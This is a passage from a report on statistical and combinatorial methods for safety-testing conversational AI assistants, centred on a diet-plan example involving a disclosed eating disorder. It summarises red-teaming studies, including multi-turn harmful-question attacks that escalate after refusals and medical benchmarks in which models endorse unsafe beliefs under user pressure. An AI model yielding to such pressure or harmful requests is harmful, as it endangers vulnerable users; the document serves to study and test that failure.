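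Testers who require every run to pass can stop testing a combination at its first failure. If an assistant fails one run in five, the first failure would take five runs on average.

Many separate bounds also need a correction. If all 60 combinations had a true failure rate of 5%, about three of them would still pass all 59 runs, on average. The simplest way to be 95% confident in all 60 bounds at once is to divide the 5% chance of error by 60, which raises the requirement to 139 runs per combination, or 8,340 in total. Bhardwaj uses a refined version of this correction.

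These numbers are valid only if the runs are independent and the system doesn't change between them. Bhardwaj warns that some providers store replies and return them when they receive an identical input, so 59 runs might contain only a few distinct replies. A provider may also update the model partway through a test.

The bound also applies only to the wording that the tester used. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. A tester can draw the wording for each of the 59 runs at random from a pool, without needing more replies, and the bound then applies to the average over that pool.

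Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate how often very rare failures occur. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful replies more common, sample from the altered model, and weight each reply by how likely the original model was to produce it compared with the altered one. A harmful reply that the original would give a tenth as often counts as 0.1 of a failure. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies to match the results of ordinary sampling. However, it requires access to the model's internals, and the experiments used single questions instead of conversations.

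### A budget for the six-event example

A complete plan for the diet-plan example would use all 720 orderings of the six events, all 256 stores that eight kinds of memory can form, and 59 runs of each combination:

720 × 256 × 59 = 10,874,880 trajectories

The smaller plan uses the greedy algorithm's ten orderings, which contain every order of three events, and the six stores that cover every pair of memories:

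10 × 6 × 59 = 3,540 trajectories

The complete plan is 3,072 times as large as the smaller plan. Neither total reflects the rule that pushback must follow a caution in the same session. Applying that rule leaves 240 possible orderings, which reduces the complete plan to 3,624,960 trajectories. The smaller plan would need an array that satisfies the rule, which might have a different number of tests.

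Because the smaller plan runs every ordering with every store, each order of three events occurs with each combination of two memories. It can miss failures that depend on anything more specific:

| What triggers the failure | Complete plan | Smaller plan |
|---|---|---|
| An order of up to three events, with up to two kinds of memory present or absent | Includes it | Includes it |
| An order of four or more events, such as D, T, N, A | Includes it | May miss it: at most 150 of the 360 orders of four occur |
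| A combination of three or more kinds of memory | Includes it | May miss it: at most 336 of the 448 combinations of three occur |
| One event directly after another | Includes it | May miss it |
| A repeated event, such as a second pushback | Misses it | Misses it |
| A long gap between two events | Misses it | Misses it |
| An error the system makes when it writes a memory before the test | Misses it, because the tester loads the stores | Misses it |

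"Includes it" means the trigger occurs in at least 59 runs, provided no earlier failure masks it. The assistant may still pass all of them, because a failure that occurs in 1% of runs has only a 45% chance of appearing at least once in 59 runs.

The complete plan is also much better at catching such rare failures. A particular order of three events with a particular combination of two memories occurs in 7,680 of the complete plan's combinations, or 453,120 runs, but may occur in only one combination of the smaller plan.

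The eating disorder is one of the eight kinds of memory, and three of the six stores contain it from the start. In runs with those three stores, the assistant already has the disclosure even when A comes before D, so only the other three stores test a request from a user who has not disclosed the disorder.

A tester can close the most worrying gaps with far fewer than ten million trajectories. Combining the 24-test array for orders of four events with the expanded set of eight stores takes 24 × 8 × 59 = 11,328 trajectories.

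### How length adds to the cost

Companies usually charge for language models by the token, a word or part of a word. Unless the provider saves its earlier work, the model has to process the whole history again at each turn. If a conversation has *T* turns, the total number of tokens it reads is

*T*(*b* + *u*) + *a* × *T*(*T* − 1)/2

where *b* is the length of the system prompt, including any memories, *u* is the length of a user message, and *a* is the length of a message and its reply together. The second term grows with the square of the number of turns. For illustration, suppose the system prompt has 1,000 tokens, each message 50 and each reply 250:

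| Turns in one session | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10,800 | 1,500 |
| 12 | 32,400 | 3,000 |
| 50 | 420,000 | 12,500 |
| 100 | 1,590,000 | 25,000 |

Doubling a conversation from 50 to 100 turns almost quadruples the number of input tokens. A new session clears the history, so two six-turn sessions use 21,600 input tokens, compared with 32,400 for one twelve-turn session.

Each six-event conversation has five messages and a new session. On the same assumptions, each takes at most 8,250 tokens of reading, so the total is at most about 29 million tokens for the smaller plan and 90 billion for the complete one. People's time may cost more than the tokens. Spending two minutes on each transcript would take 118 hours for the smaller plan and more than 360,000 hours for the complete one.

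Prompt caching reduces the cost of long conversations. The provider keeps its intermediate calculations for text the model has already processed and reuses them when a new prompt begins with exactly the same text. If cached text cost a tenth of the normal price, the reading for the 100-turn conversation would cost about 12% as much as without caching. The cost would still grow roughly with the square of the conversation's length.

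Memory can reduce this saving. If a system puts its memory store at the top of the prompt and rewrites it during the conversation, the model has to process the text after the change again, because that text no longer follows the same beginning. Prompt caching does not affect independence, because the model still generates a new reply each time. This differs from the storage of whole replies that Bhardwaj warns about.

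### Why branches from one opening are not independent

A tester can further reduce the number of replies needed by running the opening turns once and starting each test from a copy of them. Suppose the tester wants 59 replies to a diet-plan request that comes after ten turns. Separate conversations need 59 × 11 = 649 replies, while a shared opening needs 10 + 59 = 69.

However, the 59 branches all contain the same ten replies from the assistant, which may determine what happens next. Suppose that in 10% of openings the assistant says something that makes it give a strict plan every time, and in the other 90% it never does. The true failure rate is then 10%. With 59 separate conversations, the chance of seeing no failures is only 0.2%. With 59 branches from one opening, the chance is 90%, and a tester who saw none would wrongly conclude that the rate is below 5%.

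In less extreme cases, statisticians measure the similarity of branches with a correlation ρ. If each opening has *b* branches, *N* runs are worth about

*N* / (1 + (*b* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, the 59 branches are worth about nine separate conversations. Twenty openings with three branches each would be worth about 50 and would need 260 replies, which is still far fewer than 649. The formula gives only a rough guide to the strength of a clean record, and the tester has to estimate ρ from the data.

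Branches are still the right design when the tester wants to know how the assistant responds after one particular opening, because the 59 replies are independent samples for that opening. They don't support a claim about openings in general.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues describe a related error, which is multiplying probabilities as if the events were independent. Suppose two steps each succeed 10% of the time in separate tests. Both succeed 1% of the time if they are independent, but 10% of the time if one hidden factor decides both. The same applies to a harm that requires two faults, such as a poorly written memory and a model that complies under pressure.

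### What AgentAssay's figures show

The most detailed cost estimates come from *AgentAssay*, and they are one author's figures. Bhardwaj assumes that a complex run of a leading model costs $5 to $15. Checking 50 scenarios with 100 runs each would then cost $25,000 to $75,000 every time the developers changed the agent.

His own experiments were far cheaper because the tasks were short. The 7,605 runs cost $227, or about three cents each. These figures are hard to reconcile with his table of costs per run, in which no model costs more than $0.0033. At those prices, 5,250 of the runs would have cost about $6.

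Still, the two estimates give a sense of the possible range:

| Plan | At three cents a run | At $5 to $15 a run |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller plan, 3,540 runs | About $106 | $17,700 to $53,100 |
| Complete plan, 10,874,880 runs | About $325,000 | $54 million to $163 million |

Five-message conversations are probably closer to the lower price, while long conversations with tool use could approach the higher one.

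Bhardwaj also reports that a sequential test, which stops once the evidence is strong enough, needed 22 runs instead of 100. But the agents passed every run in that comparison, so the experiment shows how quickly the method can approve a reliable agent but not how well it detects a falling pass rate.

His most useful suggestion for coverage is to compute it from recorded runs. If a company has transcripts from earlier tests or real use, a program can check which requirements they meet without generating new replies. The result is a lower bound on the coverage that unlimited testing could reach, because more runs might meet more requirements. A tester could compute order coverage from existing transcripts first, then write new conversations only for the missing orders.

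The method uses no tokens only if ordinary code can recognise the events. If a language model has to decide whether a message discloses an eating disorder, the tester pays for it to read every transcript. Records also describe the version of the assistant that produced them. Bhardwaj notes that testing a new version for regressions requires new runs of that version, although the old runs can serve as the baseline. Real users' transcripts are also private, so a company may not be allowed to use them this way.

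### Sampling conversations instead of covering them

The growth laws above count the possibilities a tester hopes to exercise. A tester can instead assign each conversation a probability, draw conversations at random from that distribution, and bound the overall failure rate. The number of samples then depends on the desired bound, not on the number of possible conversations. If 299 sampled conversations contain no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, whether there are a thousand possible conversations or ten billion.

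Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to dangerous requests, such as asking how to build a bomb, in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* They point out that the 100 messages in a benchmark of 20 five-message attacks could form up to 100⁵, or ten billion, five-message sequences, of which the benchmark tests only 20.

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a programming language for writing such tests, represents each harmful question as a node in a graph, with edges between questions that have closely related meanings. A random path that never repeats a question gives the user's messages for one conversation. The tester sends them in order, and a judge checks whether any reply is harmful. If *k* of *N* independent conversations are safe, a standard formula gives an interval that contains the true rate of safe conversations with a chosen confidence, such as 95%.

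Wang and colleagues also use other distributions. One picks every question at random, ignoring the edges. Another imitates an attacker who usually moves closer to the harmful goal after an answer and backs off after a refusal. The worst model had a failure rate of at least 70% under some of the distributions. Claude Sonnet 4 and Nova Premier were the safest models tested, and Mistral-Large and DeepSeek-R1 had the highest risks. All the questions were meant to elicit harmful answers, so these rates do not describe ordinary use.

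In the diet-plan example, a tester would assign probabilities to the next event rather than to harmful questions. The choice of probabilities matters as much as the sample size. If few of the sampled conversations include a disclosure, the assistant will appear safe no matter how it responds to disclosures.

### Bounds built up from single turns

Other researchers try to derive a safety guarantee for a whole conversation from guarantees about its turns. In *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) show that simply multiplying the per-turn probabilities gives a weak guarantee. If the assistant has at least a 0.95 probability of staying safe at each turn, from any safe state, the guaranteed probability that the whole conversation is safe is only 0.60 over ten turns, 0.36 over 20 and 0.08 over 50.

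Li, Li and colleagues (2026) give the opposite limit in *TRACE*, a method for training safer models. If the chance of a first failure is at least *p* at every turn, the chance of a failure somewhere in *T* turns is at least 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵀ. With *p* = 5% and ten turns, the chance is at least 40%.

To guarantee 95% safety over ten turns by multiplying the safety rates of individual turns, a tester would have to show that the failure rate per turn is below about 0.51%, which takes 585 clean replies. Testing 59 whole conversations of ten turns takes 590 replies, so testing turns separately saves only five. Testing turns separately also assumes that the rate holds after every safe history, which no finite number of tests can establish. Testing whole conversations avoids this assumption, but the resulting bound covers only the kind of conversation the tester sampled.

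Liu and colleagues get a stronger safety guarantee by grouping conversation states into modes, which are clusters of similar histories. They bound the safety of turns within a mode separately from that of moves between modes. In their example, three of a conversation's 20 turns change the mode. A worst-case safety probability of 0.9 per turn guarantees only a 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12 probability that the whole conversation is safe. If turns within a mode are safe with probability 0.98 and moves between modes with probability 0.7, the guarantee is 0.98¹⁷ × 0.7³ ≈ 0.24.

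The modes resemble the abstract states of a coverage model, except that a program finds them and they may not have a meaning people can recognise. The formal guarantee covers only attackers who make small edits to a known message, and the experiments mostly allowed changes of up to five characters. The guarantee does not cover rephrased requests, but when Liu and colleagues tested gradual, reworded attacks on six models, the measured safety stayed above the calculated bound.

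Bounds on the risk from a single attempt also become weaker when a user can try again, especially if the system keeps progress from earlier attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues analysed a record of an agent that failed ten times at each of four steps in a dangerous task. The record would support a claim that the risk of completing the task stays below 1% for up to 185 attempts if every failure sent the agent back to the start, but only for up to ten if the agent kept its progress. They studied agents, but a memory store could have a similar effect in conversations, since a user who gets part of a harmful answer in one session may be able to continue from there in the next.

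### A failure bound beside a coverage ratio

A failure bound and a coverage ratio answer different questions about the same assistant:

| Question | Coverage ratio | Failure bound |
|---|---|---|
| Which listed situations did the tests include? | Yes, if the tester publishes the list | Only if someone labels the sampled conversations |
| How often does the assistant fail? | No | Yes, for the stated distribution |
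| Does the result depend on how common each situation is? | No | Yes |
| Do more possible conversations require more tests? | Usually, at a rate that depends on the criterion | No |

Suppose one real conversation in 2,000 contains a disclosure, a new session and then a request for a diet plan. A tester draws 299 conversations from real use, sees no failures and correctly reports a failure rate below 1%. There is an 86% chance that none of the 299 contains that sequence, so even an assistant that fails every time it occurs would probably show no failures in this test.

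A suite that covers every order of three events includes this one. But if the tester runs each conversation once, an assistant that fails 20% of the time after this order has an 80% chance of passing any single test of it. The coverage ratio is 100% whether the assistant passes or fails.

The same runs can provide both measures if the tester repeats each combination and records its results separately. If all 3,540 runs of the smaller plan pass, the average failure rate across its 60 combinations is below 0.085% with 95% confidence. That average gives every combination equal weight, but they won't be equally common in real use. If nearly all real use involved one combination, only its 59 runs would be relevant, and the bound would be 5% again.

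## Evidence on whether order matters and whether coverage finds failures

There is little evidence on whether reordering a conversation changes how safely an assistant responds, or on whether coverage criteria find more failures than random conversations on the same budget. A criterion that covers event orders is worth the cost only if both are true.

### Reordering what a user discloses

*Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tested whether earlier disclosures change how a model responds to a later message. The researchers graded disclosures on four levels: public facts (1), preferences (2), personal meaning (3) and emotional vulnerability (4). A language model played 42 invented users, each of whom made a series of disclosures at prescribed levels. The researchers then added a test message at each of the four levels, and three judge models scored the replies on 26 behaviours,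 including accepting the user's view of a situation without question, claiming human feelings and suggesting that the user talk to other people. A full comparison had 416 measurements, one for each combination of four models, four levels of test message and 26 behaviours.

Kwok and colleagues compared conversations whose disclosures rose through levels 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 with conversations that used the same levels in five other orders, such as 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 3, 4. All six orders had the same mean depth and reached the same deepest level at the same position. Only 5 of the 416 measurements differed significantly. When they compared the falling order 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 with two reorderings, 1 of 416 measurements differed significantly.

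Holding the position of the deepest disclosure fixed leaves part of the effect of order untested. The deepest disclosure always came last in the rising group and first in the falling group, and the levels of the last two disclosures never changed within a group. A separate test moved the deepest disclosure by placing a single level-4 message at each of the first six positions in an eight-message conversation that was otherwise all level 1. This changed 8 of 376 measurements (the main text gives 375).

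The test message came after all the disclosures in every conversation, so the study never compared a request made before a disclosure with the same request made after it. The diet-plan rule depends on that comparison. The simulated user also wrote new messages for each order, so the wording changed along with the order of the disclosure levels. With only 42 users, the study could easily have missed small effects. The 26 behaviours describe how a model relates to a user, not whether its advice is safe.

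The same method did detect other effects of history. When two conversations ended at the same level but had different histories, 119 of 832 measurements differed (14.3%). When the researchers compared four histories that each stayed at a single level, 148 of 416 measurements differed. When they varied the level and number of deeper disclosures together, from one level-2 message to five level-4 messages, 85 of 416 measurements differed according to the main text, or 109 according to an appendix table.

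Kwok and colleagues suggest that accumulated exposure to deep disclosures matters more than their order. But when they varied only the mean depth, keeping the deepest level and its position fixed, just 10 of 1,248 measurements changed. The joint comparison may have found more changes only because its conditions differed more from each other, and they acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of depth, duration and recency.

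The effects also faded over later messages. In 38 combinations of model and behaviour, the model behaved differently after a conversation that rose to level 4 than after one that stayed at level 1. After four more level-1 messages, 30 of these differences were still detectable, and the median effect was 58% of its original size. In one conversation, a user told GPT-5.6 Sol about panic attacks and then moved on to schedules and portfolio requirements. When the user later needed to find a project rubric, the model still advised what to do if the search brought on another attack.

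### Reordering pressure from a patient

In *MedPRESS*, Joy and Farhan (2026) measured a safety outcome using a benchmark of 600 medical conversations, each with five user messages. The first message states an unsafe belief. The next three press the model to agree by citing personal experience, other people's opinions, and outside evidence such as articles or videos, and the last demands agreement. Another language model judged whether each reply supported the belief.

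In this fixed order, 58.5% of replies to personal experience were unsafe, compared with 39.0% of replies to other people's opinions, which came next. The drop could be due to the kind of pressure or its position. To separate the two, Joy and Farhan shuffled the four pressure messages for six models while keeping the first message in place.

| Model | Unsafe replies, fixed order | Unsafe replies, shuffled | Conversations with a failure, fixed order | Conversations with a failure, shuffled |
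|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.0% | 48.3% | 86.2% | 82.6% |
| Phi-4 | 56.1% | 54.3% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.8% | 44.9% | 92.9% | 86.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52.4% | 44.6% | 91.6% | 83.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 21.9% | 17.0% | 50.3% | 42.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.1% | 63.2% | 94.7% | 95.2% |

Shuffling reduced the rate of unsafe replies for five of the six models, by about 2 to 8 percentage points. Every model except GPT-5.4 Mini still failed at least once in more than 80% of its conversations. Failures can therefore occur without the escalating order, although order affects how often they occur. Llama gave more unsafe replies after shuffling, but in fewer conversations, so the rate of unsafe replies and the share of conversations with a failure can move in opposite directions.

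Each case used only one random order, and the results are averaged over all orders. Four messages have 24 possible orders, so each order was used in about 25 of the 600 cases. One order could be far more dangerous than the rest without changing the average much. Some shuffled conversations may also read oddly, because the final demand criticises the model for continuing to refuse, which makes less sense after a single refusal.

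Neither experiment measures a safety outcome after a disclosure, but a tester could do so with the diet-plan example. The tester would write one fixed message for each of D, M and T, send them in all six orders, and end every conversation with the same request for a strict diet plan. If one order produced strict plans 20% of the time and another 30%, a tester who ran each order 300 times would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

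### When a summary of the history can replace order

If failures depend on a summary of the history and not on the exact order of events, testers can cover the summary's values instead of every order. The summary is then a state variable, and like any abstract state, it is detailed enough only if histories with the same value are equally likely to lead to a failure.

The seven disclosures in Kwok and colleagues' rising conversations can be arranged in 630 ways (7! divided by 2! × 2! × 2!), while their joint comparison of level and duration has only nine conditions. For behaviours like the ones they measured, a tester would probably learn more from those nine conditions than from hundreds of reorderings. The position of the deepest disclosure would be a poor way to summarise a conversation, because changing it had so little effect.

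The argument does not apply to events that change which replies are safe, such as the disclosure, or events that change where the assistant has to find the disclosure, such as a new session. Testers should therefore test every order of D, N and A. For the other events, they can test a few summary values, such as zero, one or three messages of distress, and a gap of one, five or 20 messages between the disclosure and the request. They should prioritize the gap, because the effects of a disclosure faded within four messages in Kwok and colleagues' study.

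### Event-order bugs in mobile applications

Even when order matters, failures that depend on it may be too rare to justify special tests. For an undergraduate thesis, *Black-Box Testing Mobile Applications Using Sequence Covering Arrays*, Ratliff (2018) read 592 reports of security flaws in the Android operating system, published between August 2015 and December 2017, along with the code changes that fixed them. He attributed 49 of the flaws, about 8%, to a sequence of events. All 49 were rated between "moderate" and "critical" in severity.

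One of these flaws let a guest user change Wi-Fi settings that stayed in force for the phone's owner. Finding it takes three events in order: switching to the guest account, changing the settings and switching back. Other events can come between them, so a sequence covering array for triples would include them in that order. Another flaw let a thief bypass the protection against resetting a stolen phone. The full exploit took seven steps and the flaw appeared after four. An ordinary sequence covering array might have missed it because most of those steps were possible only immediately after the previous one.

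The 8% figure depends on which flaws Ratliff included. He concentrated on reports that linked to Android's source code, which left out most flaws in the kernel and in hardware drivers. Those flaws were less likely to involve event order, so the share among all Android flaws may be lower. He also excluded flaws that depended on both a sequence and a particular data value. The equivalent failures in conversations, which need both a certain order and a certain wording, may be common.

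Ratliff's review shows that event-order bugs exist and can be serious, but not that order coverage finds them more efficiently than other methods. He also tested two lock-screen applications with arrays covering every order of four events, but did not compare the arrays with random orderings. Even bypassing a lock screen would therefore not show that the arrays worked better than chance. The 2012 field test of sequence covering arrays also lacked this comparison.

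### Whether coverage inside a network predicts failures

Researchers have studied the link between coverage and failures more closely for neural networks, but they disagree about it. Wei and colleagues describe coverage criteria as effective for small networks, while Guo and colleagues list the link between coverage and the goals of testing as an open problem in their review.

Wei and colleagues argue that the older criteria, which are based on individual neurons, fail for language models. Researchers developed those criteria mainly for systems such as image classifiers, where a tiny change to the input can cause an error. Harmful requests differ from harmless ones in meaning, and any change of topic activates different neurons, even if it is unrelated to safety. Some of the criteria also have little room to rise. The simplest, the share of neurons that at least one test activates, was already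 about 99% or higher for a plain set of harmful prompts on all three models tested.

Wei and colleagues compared these criteria with their own, RACC, by changing a set of harmful prompts in controlled ways. Coverage under a useful criterion should rise when they add prompts that make the model fail and barely change when they add harmless or repetitive ones. The table shows the average change in coverage on SorryBench, a collection of harmful prompts.

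| Change to the test suite | Six RACC criteria | Five neuron criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Add more ordinary harmful prompts | +5.8% | +8.7% |
| Add prompts that succeeded as attacks | +7.7% | +9.6% |
| Add rewordings of existing prompts | +1.7% | +7.8% |
| Add harmless prompts | +0.8% | +21.6% |
| Replace some prompts with successful attacks | +3.3% | +1.6% |
| Replace some prompts with harmless ones | −4.9% | +16.8% |

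The neuron criteria rose most when the added prompts could not reveal a safety failure, which is good evidence that neuron coverage is a poor guide for safety testing. RACC changed little when those prompts were added, and it fell when harmless prompts replaced harmful ones.

The evidence that RACC rises more with prompts that cause failures is weaker. Successful attacks raised it by 7.7%, while the same number of ordinary harmful prompts raised it by 5.8%. For Vicuna, one of the three models, both gains were 7.6%. The difference was clearer on a second collection, ORBench, where the gain on one RACC criterion was 13.2% with ordinary prompts and 26.8% with successful attacks.

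Another limitation is that Wei and colleagues started with prompts they already knew would succeed and showed that adding them raises coverage. A tester needs to know the reverse, whether choosing prompts to raise coverage will uncover unknown failures. Wei and colleagues also claim some benefit of this kind, reporting that RACC helps testers select successful attack prompts faster. All these results concern single prompts, not conversations.

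### Random conversations as a competitor

No published study appears to compare trajectory or memory criteria with random conversations for the same amount of testing. The closest comparison is Elyasaf and colleagues' experiment on ordinary software, where order coverage was slightly worse than random tests at finding a bug triggered by two consecutive events.

The greedy algorithm has a modest advantage over random ordering. When the six events of the diet-plan example are put in random order, any given order of three of them occurs in one test out of six on average. Ten random orderings therefore include it 84% of the time, while the greedy algorithm's ten orderings always do. This advantage shrinks when the tester repeats the conversations to allow for random replies.

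Suppose the budget is 590 conversations. One tester runs each of the ten orderings 59 times, and another runs 590 random orderings once each. The assistant has a fault that produces an unsafe reply in 5% of the conversations that contain its trigger. Ignoring the rule about when pushback can occur, the chances of seeing at least one failure are:

| Trigger of the fault | Ten orderings, 59 runs each | 590 random orderings |
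|---|---|---|
| An order of three events | At least 95% | 99% |
| An order of four events | At most 40%, averaged over all such orders | 71% |

The random suite does better on orders of four because it keeps adding new ones, whereas the fixed array repeats the same ten conversations. A tester can combine the two methods by randomly swapping the event labels in the array before each of the 59 rounds. If every D becomes an M, every M a T, and so on, the result is still a covering array. Each order of three then occurs in at least 59 runs, and the chance of catching an order of four rises to about 71%. But few exact conversations occur more than once, so the tester can't estimate any one conversation's failure rate.

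This calculation applies to random orderings of a chosen list of events. Conversations drawn from real use would cover far fewer rare sequences, because most contain no disclosure.

### An experiment with planted faults

Researchers could settle the question by planting known faults in an assistant and counting how many the tests for each criterion find on the same budget. A small program between the tester and the assistant could plant the faults. It would read the event labels and, when a trigger occurs, either delete the disclosure from the text that the model receives or sometimes replace a safe reply with a strict plan. The people who plant the faults should not write the tests.

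The choice of faults could decide the result. If every trigger were an order of three events, order coverage would win by design. The set should therefore include faults that suit each criterion, and at least one that none of them targets:

| Planted fault | Trigger | Criterion that should reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Gives anyone a dangerous diet plan | A | Message coverage |
| Forgets the disclosure after a change of subject | D, T, A in order | Coverage of orders of three |
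| Saves only the last topic of a session | D, T, N, A in order | Coverage of orders of four |
| Loses the disclosure if the session ends on a sensitive topic | N from session–sensitive, then A directly | Transition pairs |
| Gives in after two pushbacks in a row | P, P, A with nothing in between | Runs of three transitions |
| Ignores the disorder unless another health condition is stored | Eating disorder stored without the other condition | Pairs of memories |
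| Forgets the disclosure after 20 messages | A long gap between D and A | None, unless the tester adds a gap requirement |

The researchers would then build suites for each criterion, along with suites of single messages and random conversations. Every suite needs the same total number of messages or tokens, rather than the same number of tests, because some methods produce longer tests. For example, when an array placed an event before one it depended on, Ratliff inserted the missing event at the front, which lengthened the test. If a suite meets all of its criterion's requirements early, the researchers should use the remaining messages or tokens for new versions of that suite. Because any one suite can do well by chance, they should generate perhaps a hundred for each criterion and compare the averages.

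Much of this would take almost no compute, because the triggers consist of events and memories, and a program can check which scripts contain them without generating any replies. Only the most promising suites need to run on a real assistant. For each of those runs, the researchers should record whether the trigger occurred in the script, whether it occurred in the actual conversation, and whether the judge flagged the unsafe reply. If a suite triggers a fault but the judge misses the unsafe reply, changing the coverage criterion won't help. Running the same suites on the unmodified assistant would show how many of the reported failures are unrelated to the planted faults.

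Researchers should report the number of faults found for each kind of trigger as well as the total, because the total depends on the mix of faults. To weight the kinds realistically, they would need a review of real conversation failures like Ratliff's review for Android. For each failure, they would cut the transcript down to the fewest events and memories that still reproduce it. Ratliff cites earlier reviews of thousands of bug reports for ordinary software, in which no failure depended on a combination of more than six input values. There is no comparable figure for conversations, so testers can't yet say whether testing orders of three events is enough.
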